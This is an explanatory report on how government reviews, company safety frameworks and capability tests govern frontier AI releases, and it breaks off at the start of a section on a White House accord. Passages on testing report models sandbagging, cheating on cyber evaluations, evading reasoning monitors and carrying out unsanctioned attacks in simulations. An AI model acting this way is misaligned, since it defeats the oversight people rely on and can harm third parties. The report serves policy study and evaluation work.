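# How government security reviews, company governance and capability tests could be combined in the release of AI models

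## What stands between a trained AI model and its release?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. A small number of companies build such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In the United States, they don't need a federal licence to sell a new one, but three groups may examine it first. Testers run capability evaluations, which measure what the model can do, especially in dangerous fields such as cyberattack or biology. Company officers, and sometimes the board, decide under the company's own rules whether to release it. Government agencies look for risks to national security.

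These reviews developed separately. They often cover the same model in the same few weeks, but the reviewers ask different questions and differ even more in their power to act on the answers.

### The stages of a release

Claude Mythos Preview is a good example of this process. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, declined to release it to the public, and published a great deal about how it had handled the model. A system card is a developer's description of a new model and its tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview is more than 240 pages long.

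The developer first trains the model on a very large body of data, then trains it further to behave as an assistant. The model changes throughout training, so engineers save copies at intervals, called snapshots. They also keep a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because testers cannot measure a dangerous ability if the model refuses every request that would reveal it. Testers therefore do not always examine the version that users get. Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on several snapshots of Mythos Preview and reported the highest scores. The slower work with human participants used an earlier helpful-only snapshot, and the company concluded from the automated scores that this snapshot was about as capable as the final model.

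Internal use begins well before a model is announced. Anthropic's staff got an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. The company had first held it back for a 24-hour review to check that it would not damage internal systems. Anthropic had never before set aside time for such a review ahead of widespread internal use.

Testing overlaps with both of these stages. Besides automated tests, Anthropic used uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task, and red teaming, in which experts try to get harmful help from it. Outside groups, including government organisations, ran their own evaluations. Anthropic then compared the results with its capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which stronger safeguards or a review become due. For example, a model crosses one of these thresholds if it can significantly help people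 with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had crossed this threshold, and applied the safeguards anyway. This seems sensible when it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, at least where the safeguards already exist.

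Safeguards keep people from misusing or stealing a capable model, and keep the model itself from acting harmfully. For Mythos Preview, they included classifiers, separate programs that monitor exchanges in real time and block dangerous content about weapons. Some vetted users can get an exemption. Anthropic could also respond quickly to a jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block), and it had security controls against theft of the model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work.

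The developer may next release the model to trusted partners, vetted organisations that get it before the public does. Mythos Preview went no further than this stage. Anthropic gave it to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026). They were to use it for defensive security work, so that defenders could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. By early June, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, according to the company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). That count does not show how many of the flaws the partners had fixed.

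At general release, the company stops choosing its users one by one and has to rely more on safeguards. What the public can do with a model therefore depends on those safeguards as well as on the model itself. Developers can also split a release by giving different users the same model with different safeguards. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, a private guide from mythos.one, describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as a single model with two sets of safeguards. Fable 5.1 has been on general release since 1 September 2026, while Mythos 5.1 is open only to vetted organisations.

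Companies continue to make updates after a model's release. In October 2026, Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for security professionals, with fewer blocks for those who qualify. Such a change can matter as much as a new model because it alters what people can do with a system that reviewers have already examined.

If someone finds a jailbreak in a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can change the filters for every user at once. An open-weight model, such as those released by the Chinese company DeepSeek, is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. The developer cannot change these copies, and their owners can remove the safeguards. A review of such a model is therefore useful only before the weights go online. For this reason, the NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, recommended that the government set criteria for which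 open-weight models should be tested before release.

### Three questions and four powers

Testers assess what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold, but their findings do not settle whether to release it. A strong score on a hacking test is a reason for caution but also, as Project Glasswing showed, a reason to get the model to defenders quickly.

Company officers decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards. They work under a safety framework, the developer's published rules on thresholds, safeguards and who approves a release. Staff may also prepare a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview is close to one. It describes how a model with the wrong goals might cause serious harm, and what stands in the way. Anthropic judged the overall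 risk to be very low, but higher than for its earlier models. Three days after publication, it corrected the document to say that its red-teamers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system as readers might have thought. The correction is a good argument for writing the evidence down, since nobody could have spotted the difference from the conclusion alone.

Government reviewers want to know how a model would affect national security, and what the state should protect or repair before others can use the model. They can draw on knowledge that a company lacks, some of it classified. They also have reason to consider the whole industry, whereas a company's officers are responsible for one firm's products.

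These questions can have different answers for the same model. Anthropic's testers found that Mythos Preview could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic nevertheless concluded under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that catastrophic risks remained low. That assessment covered known and novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not cyberattacks. Anthropic withheld the model largely because of its cyber abilities, and stated that the policy had not required this. A less cautious company with the same policy could apparently have released the model without breaking its own rules.

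The reviewers also differ in their decision rights. A decision right is the recognised power to approve, delay, restrict or stop a step in a release. Much of the confusion about who "reviews" AI models goes away once one separates four powers:

- **To see.** The reviewer gets the model itself, or at least the test results.
- **To advise.** The reviewer tells the developer what it found and what it would change, and the developer may ignore it.
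- **To delay.** The next step waits until the reviewer has finished or a fixed number of days has run out.
- **To stop.** The step does not go ahead if the reviewer objects.

An agency can have the first two powers without the others, and the US government's testers were in roughly that position for most of the period since 2023. In practice, the powers also depend on one another. Access is much less useful if the model launches before the tests are complete, and a long delay may amount to a stop when competitors release new models every few months. A power can also come from outside the arrangement that set up the review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the US administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model in June 2026, even though the administration's new review scheme was voluntary.

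### From voluntary commitments to a withheld model

In the United States, review before release began as a promise by companies. On 21 July 2023 seven of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) committed at the White House to internal and external security testing before release (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Under the full text, published in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), testers were to look at help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, at cyberattack, and at whether a model could copy itself. The companies also promised to publish reports on significant new models. But the promises covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and they gave no outside body the right to examine a model or delay its release.

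President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) added a legal duty to report. It directed the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act, a law on industry and national defence, to make developers of the largest models tell the government their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of their red teaming. Until the department set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. An advantage of this threshold over a capability threshold is that developers can calculate the figure before training starts. However, it is only a rough guide to danger, because two models trained with the same computing power can have quite different abilities. Of the four powers, the reporting duty gave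 the government the power to see test results but not to delay or stop a release.

On 29 August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that Anthropic and OpenAI would give the institute, a new body inside the Commerce Department, access to their major new models before and after public release. In return, the institute planned to suggest safety improvements, together with its British counterpart. MeriTalk reported that the British institute had already tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch that June. The American agreements were memoranda of understanding, which were not legally binding, according to Jackson (2024) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. They also left out the other frontier developers and, as the Congressional Research Service later pointed out, made no provision for telling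 the public about the tests.

The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, President Trump's first day back in office, but the agreements stayed in place. That June, the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced plans to turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI continued to test models and published an evaluation of DeepSeek, although many had expected it to shift from safety towards helping the industry move faster.

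Anthropic reported that its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching the fault. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the company feared large-scale AI-driven attacks within the year. Anthropic had been discussing the model's abilities with US officials, but it presented the decision to withhold the model as its own. In effect, a private company had decided which organisations could repair their software first. This may well have been better than an ordinary launch, but it depended on one developer's judgement, and another developer with a similar model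 had no federal duty to do the same.

The US government's approach changed within weeks. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated versions of earlier ones. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from an approach that prioritized rapid innovation, and noted reports that the administration was considering pre-clearance of new models.

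The administration did not adopt pre-clearance, which would have let the government block a model's release. Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but called it off that day, saying he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) traces the order back to Mythos Preview. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), an earlier outline would have given the government 90 days to assess the most capable models. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, allows up to 30 days, only for companies that choose to take part, and rules out mandatory licensing.

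## What can capability tests establish before a release?

A capability test can show convincingly that a model can do something dangerous. It provides much weaker evidence that a model cannot, because a failed attempt may only mean that the testers tried too few times, gave the model poor tools or ran out of time. This is a problem because a company that wants to release a model, or an agency that has to advise on the release, often needs evidence that the model lacks a dangerous capability.

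### How testers run an evaluation

Testers first specify who might attack, what harm the attackers might do, and which steps they would need help with. A model that makes an expert twice as fast poses a different threat from one that lets a novice do the expert's work, so the two need different tests.

The testers then turn the threat into tasks that a model can attempt safely. For cyberattacks, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses cyber ranges, which it describes as simulated networks that experts build so that a model can attempt an attack from beginning to end. Biological threats are harder to test because nobody can let a volunteer finish making a weapon. Testers rely instead on written questions, computer tasks and trials that cover only part of the work.

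The next step is elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability with tools, prompts and computing power. AISI found that raising the usual limits on computing changed the measured ability of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) and how fast the field appeared to be advancing. Testers often set these limits in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes an AISI estimate from February 2026 that allowed 2.5 million tokens per task. On AISI's hardest range, a typical successful run by a newer model used 73.1 million, about 29 times as many. A tester with a limit of 2.5 million tokens would very probably have reported that this model could not break in.

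Testers can simply count successes, but many tests also give credit for partial progress, which can warn testers that a model is getting close to full success. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Testers also need to read the records of each run, since a model can reach a goal by a route that would not exist outside the test. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

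Someone then has to compare the scores with a capability threshold. Thresholds usually describe what a model could do in the world, while a score measures what it did on certain tasks, so the comparison requires judgement even when the scores are precise.

Safeguards need a separate test, in which testers try to get dangerous help from the model with its protections switched on. Even if the protections hold, the model's underlying ability still matters, because someone may later find a jailbreak or steal the weights. Safeguard tests also go out of date as attackers improve. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems.

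### AISI's hardest network test

In December 2026, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* reported the results of testing the two OpenAI models on a new range called Zero Energy. AISI wanted to know whether a model could find its own way into a well-protected company network where nobody had planted a weakness.

The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The network has separate sections for corporate work, management and research. Its protections include signed or encrypted internal traffic and software that guards individual machines. The model starts on one computer connected to the network, without a login for the company's systems. Its goal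 is to recover the stored, scrambled password of the research section's main administrator, which would give it control of that section. AISI gave the models no guidance beyond this goal.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its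 earlier ranges.

AISI had misconfigured a router in the test, so a model could fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network and reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. This made the test easier than AISI had intended, and the result is poor evidence of whether models can breach the outer defences. The mistake probably does not explain the whole result, since the models still had to defeat the hardened services inside, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range.

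Zorz lists other limits of the test. Nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack. AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small and, unusually for today, used no cloud services. The test therefore does not show that either model could get past an alert security team at a large bank. It also does not set an upper limit on what the models can do, because AISI thought that better tools, larger budgets or a human guiding the model might have improved the results.

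Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cyber ability if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached this threshold. It later rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical at launch, and AISI said that its results supported a Critical rating for both models.

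Zero Energy fits the part of the definition about new attacks quite well, apart from the router, but it is less informative about real-world critical systems. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, came closer to these with challenges on real software and hardware. Its paper *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's success rate was 63% on Easy challenges, 30% on Medium and 39% on Hard, and that it solved none of the Elite ones. The higher rate on Hard than on Medium suggests that human difficulty labels are only a rough guide to what a model can do.

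### Why inability is harder to show

One success under fair conditions proves that a model can do a task. Failures only make it less likely that the model can, and a few failed runs are weaker evidence than many.

Suppose a model fails all 10 attempts at an attack. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 10 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup>, which is still 5% when *p* is about 0.26. So at 95% confidence, the testers can rule out only success rates above about 26%. An attacker with a 26% chance on each attempt would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts.

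It takes 59 failures in a row to bring the upper limit on a model's success rate below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%. At GPT-6 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 59 runs would come to about $25,000, which is small compared with the cost of developing a frontier model. The same arithmetic gives a lower limit when a model succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, which puts its true success rate on this range above roughly 78%.

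All of this assumes that the runs are independent and that the testers use the model as well as an attacker would. If the testers use it less well, extra runs repeat the same error, and the result looks more certain than it is.

Another illustrative example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 20% of models like the one under review are dangerous, and that the test raises a false alarm for 10% of the harmless ones. With good elicitation it catches 90% of the dangerous models, and with weak elicitation only 60%. For 1,000 such models, the results would be:

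| | Test catches 90% | Test catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 20 | 80 |
| Harmless models that pass | 720 | 720 |
| Chance that a model which passes is dangerous | 2.7% | 10% |

A pass lowers the estimated risk from 20% to 2.7% if elicitation was good, but only by half if it was weak. A reviewer who sees a single pass cannot tell which of these tests produced it, so a report that a model "passed" is of little use unless it also describes the tools, budget and number of attempts. The 20% is a guess, and reviewers might well disagree more about it than about the test.

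### How fast abilities are growing

Test results also become outdated. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress with time horizons. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, lets models attempt the same tasks, and estimates how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer for people. A model with a 50% time horizon of five hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person five hours, however long the model itself needs.

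Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that these horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, roughly tenfold a year. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that METR could check. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. At METR's rate, horizons grow by a factor of about 2.6 in that time, so a test that looks far too hard when work begins may be within models' reach by the time it is ready. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range to challenge models for much longer.

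The same progress makes the measurements less precise. Most of the tasks behind METR's original figures took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Once a model solves nearly all the tasks in a set, few are left to show where its ability ends. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A reviewer planning for the most the model might be able to do would have had to assume a horizon of 66 hours.

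Longer tasks would narrow the interval, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two specialists attempt each task would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the work of designing the tasks.

The trend in time horizons seems more reliable than the estimate for any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is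 much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trend can help an agency plan its next tests, but a release decision concerns one model, whose estimate is much less certain.

It is also unclear how far the figures apply to tasks without checkable answers. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These findings are a good reason not to read a horizon of 27 hours as the ability to do any 27-hour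 job. They are less reassuring about cyberattacks, because an attacker can usually check whether a break-in has worked and try again if it hasn't.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell when it is being tested may perform differently during tests, and the calculations above do not account for this. In April 2026, AISI reported on an AI agent that it had placed in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research.

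A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In the second illustrative example, this would lower the share of dangerous models that the test catches. In the worst case, every dangerous model would perform just like a harmless one on the test. The test would then flag only 10% of dangerous models, the same as its false alarm rate, and a pass would leave the risk at 20%, the same as before the test.

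If a model succeeds at a capability test, knowing that it was being tested does little to weaken the evidence. A model that breaks into a hardened network has the ability to do so, even if it knew the network was a simulation. Such knowledge is a bigger problem in tests of what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to cause harm. The model might behave better because it expects scrutiny, or attack more readily because it believes the target is imaginary.

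AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test of GPT-6 Astra in which other AI models simulated the whole environment. AISI used a simulation because AI agents had recently attacked real targets during evaluations. It turned off the filters that normally block such attacks to see what the model would attempt. GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The simulation kept outsiders safe, but it leaves some doubt about whether the model would do the same on a real network.

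Testers can look for sandbagging directly. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and also found many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The method depends on models writing down the reasoning that actually guides them, and METR expected that extending it to more capable models would take considerable work.

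### What testers need, and what they get

Testers' most basic requirement is access to a version of the model without safeguards, and the leading public testers often get it. AISI had it for both Astra models, and CAISI, its American counterpart, often gets it or something close. But these arrangements are voluntary in both countries, so access depends on each developer's continued agreement.

Time is a bigger problem. AISI's work on GPT-6.2 Astra ran from 10 to 13 November, according to Constantin, and OpenAI launched the model within about a week. Four days were enough because the range already existed and the model succeeded on it. If the model had failed all 12 runs, its true success rate could still have been as high as 22%, and AISI would have needed to find out whether better tools or a larger budget changed the result. GPT-6 Astra's median run took almost two days, so one more round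 of testing would have used up much of the four days. The window of up to 30 days under Executive Order 14409 would allow several rounds, but it would be too short to build a new range like Zero Energy.

Testers therefore need permanent staff to build and repair tests between releases, as well as people to run them when a model arrives. Zero Energy required expertise in network defence, AI agents and measurement, and it still went into use with a misconfigured router. Test runs also produce far more text than the people interpreting them can read closely. AISI has published one tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and another that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough. These tools save labour, but a person still has to decide whether a strange success was an attack or a flaw in the test.

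Only the developer has some of the necessary information. In the GPT-5 evaluation, OpenAI answered a checklist from METR, and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Outsiders may see much less than the testers do. METR later studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and was free to share its main conclusions about risk. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster.

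Current reviews therefore seem reasonably able to confirm that a model has a dangerous ability, at least for cyberattacks. They are much less able to show that a model lacks one, particularly when testers have only a few days and the model may detect that it is being tested.

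## Who decides on a release inside an AI company?

At Anthropic and OpenAI, senior executives decide whether to release a model. Staff test the model, write assessments and give advice, while the board mostly supervises. Capability tests rarely show that a model is safe, so the executives usually have to decide on incomplete evidence. They are also responsible for the company's revenue and competitive position. A safety framework can protect the decision from commercial pressure only if someone else can make the executives follow it.

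### Anthropic

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the company listed as current on 2 December took effect on 8 July. The policy centres on the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The report covers all the company's public models and the riskier internal ones. It sets out how they might cause a catastrophe, what the tests found, which safeguards exist, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

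Anthropic's experts carry out the assessment and draft the report. Colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The draft and comments go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any release that depends on it can go ahead. They then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects directors. So under this policy, the board and the trust can normally see this material and give advice, but they have no procedure for delaying or stopping a particular release.

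Anthropic's board and trust get a vote only when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, in which case both must explicitly approve the report. This is the company's term for concluding that AI is creating a high level of risk across the industry, but that its own model would add little because competitors' models are already dangerous. Requiring more signatures here seems sensible, since a company under commercial pressure will find it easy to believe that someone else would release a similar model anyway. But the safeguard depends on someone judging whether the argument played a "major role", and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy.

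Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with every release, but it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Staff could therefore be using such a model for weeks before anyone outside the company can read about its risks.

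Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases, proposes changes to the policy and receives reports that someone has broken it, which is a lot of power for one person. Anthropic has added some checks. Staff can send their reports to another executive instead, and complaints about the officer must go to at least one director. At least 200 employees see the complete Risk Report. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, though not whether its decisions were good. The chief executive and the officer can propose changes to the policy, but the board has to approve them after consulting the trust.

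### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that improves itself. It has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before its release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

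At OpenAI, staff first run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, uses the report to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper testing. A Safeguards Report then describes how harm could occur, how well the protections work and how much risk remains. The group recommends whether to release the model, and the chief executive or a delegate accepts or rejects the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Changes to the framework go through the same process, so leadership can change it without the prior board vote that Anthropic requires.

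GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI put through this process at the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability and was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and judged the safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI launched the model two days later, at first limiting access to its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

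OpenAI had some evidence for that judgement. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, researchers gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor. When researchers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught. OpenAI's leaders knew of this weakness and released the model anyway. Astra's unsanctioned attacks in AISI's simulations also suggest that OpenAI's own tests made the model look safer than it was.

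In the 2025 framework, OpenAI said that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and that it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level. On 18 August, eleven days after the first warning, the company announced that it was preparing a new version and had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Yet OpenAI justified the September release under the existing framework and did not mention a new one. It did explain that the safeguards had to cover malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. It is debatable whether the pause honoured the promise to halt development, because smaller-scale work had continued, and it was probably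 less than most readers of the 2025 text would have expected.

OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's, and conclude that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Unlike Anthropic's rule, this one limits how far the safeguards can fall, but it doesn't require the extra approval that Anthropic's does. A company could combine the two rules, which would be better than using either alone.

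### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* gave the decision to councils rather than to named officers, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. Once a model reached one of the framework's "critical capability levels", the company could make it generally available only after the appropriate internal body had found the safety case adequate. Councils can bring in more expertise than two officers, but outsiders will find it harder to tell who was responsible for a bad decision.

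| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the tests | Internal experts, with some outside testers | Staff, with some outside testers | Company evaluators |
| Writes the report | Internal experts | Staff | Company staff, as a safety case |
| Recommends | No separate body; colleagues comment | Safety Advisory Group | No separate body named |
| Decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | Internal councils |
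| Board's role | Learns of the decision; board and trust must approve if marginal risk is central | Committee oversees; board can reverse | None stated |
| Changes the rules | Board, on a proposal from the two officers | Leadership, on the group's advice | No procedure stated |

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, tied the company's decision more closely to the risk level. Meta would not release a model it rated high risk, and would stop developing one it rated critical. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 set numerical targets, such as a model answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests about dangerous subjects. Outsiders can check a number more easily than a phrase like "sufficiently minimize", but this one measures how often the model refuses, and a single answer could still do great harm.

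### Who controls the boards

Anthropic's trust holds a special class of shares with no economic value, which lets it elect a majority of the company's seven directors. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists four trustees as of October 2026: Stubbs, the health executive Neil Buddy Shah, the security expert Richard Fontaine and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. The trustees hold no equity in the company and are independent of its managers and investors, as Anthropic noted when Bernanke joined. A fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. That move may have been proper, but trustees who might later work for the company have a reason to stay on good terms with its managers.

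Anthropic's public share filing of 26 October 2026 added a second source of control. *Fortune* described the terms in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). Through a joint company, the seven co-founders hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on almost everything except the election of the directors whom the trust chooses. They keep these votes even if they give away most of their wealth, and lose them only if fewer than three founders remain in the joint company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, although the company's rules allow it to be amended.

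Critics of the plan told investors that they would have little say over the company's direction. This may be an advantage for release decisions, because public shareholders who wanted faster launches could not vote in a new board majority. The arrangement does much less to limit pressure from competitors, customers or the founders' own ambitions. The trust's influence over a particular release is also indirect and slow. Outside the marginal-risk cases, it would have to work through the directors it elects, who could replace the chief executive.

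Since a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has appointed the directors of OpenAI Group, the company that develops and sells the models. Delaware's attorney general, who reviewed the restructuring, announced that the Safety and Security Committee would sit within the foundation. The committee could require further safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own thresholds would have allowed the release. On safety matters, the company's directors were to consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

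The committee formally has a stronger power than Anthropic's trust because it can stop a single model without replacing anyone. However, nearly the same people sat on both boards at the start, so the foundation was not a very independent check. OpenAI published three accounts of the Astra decision in August and September 2026, but none mentioned the committee, so the public cannot tell whether it played an important part in private.

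Founders also control the older companies. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta. No outside body like the trust or the foundation elects either company's directors.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a two-page agreement on how companies should control their frontier models. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the White House commitments of 2023, did not sign.

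The press has used two names for the agreement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Both accounts describe the same day, six companies and four points, so they evidently refer to one agreement. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI, and on the day of the signing Trump ordered federal agencies to use it.

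The accord has four layers:

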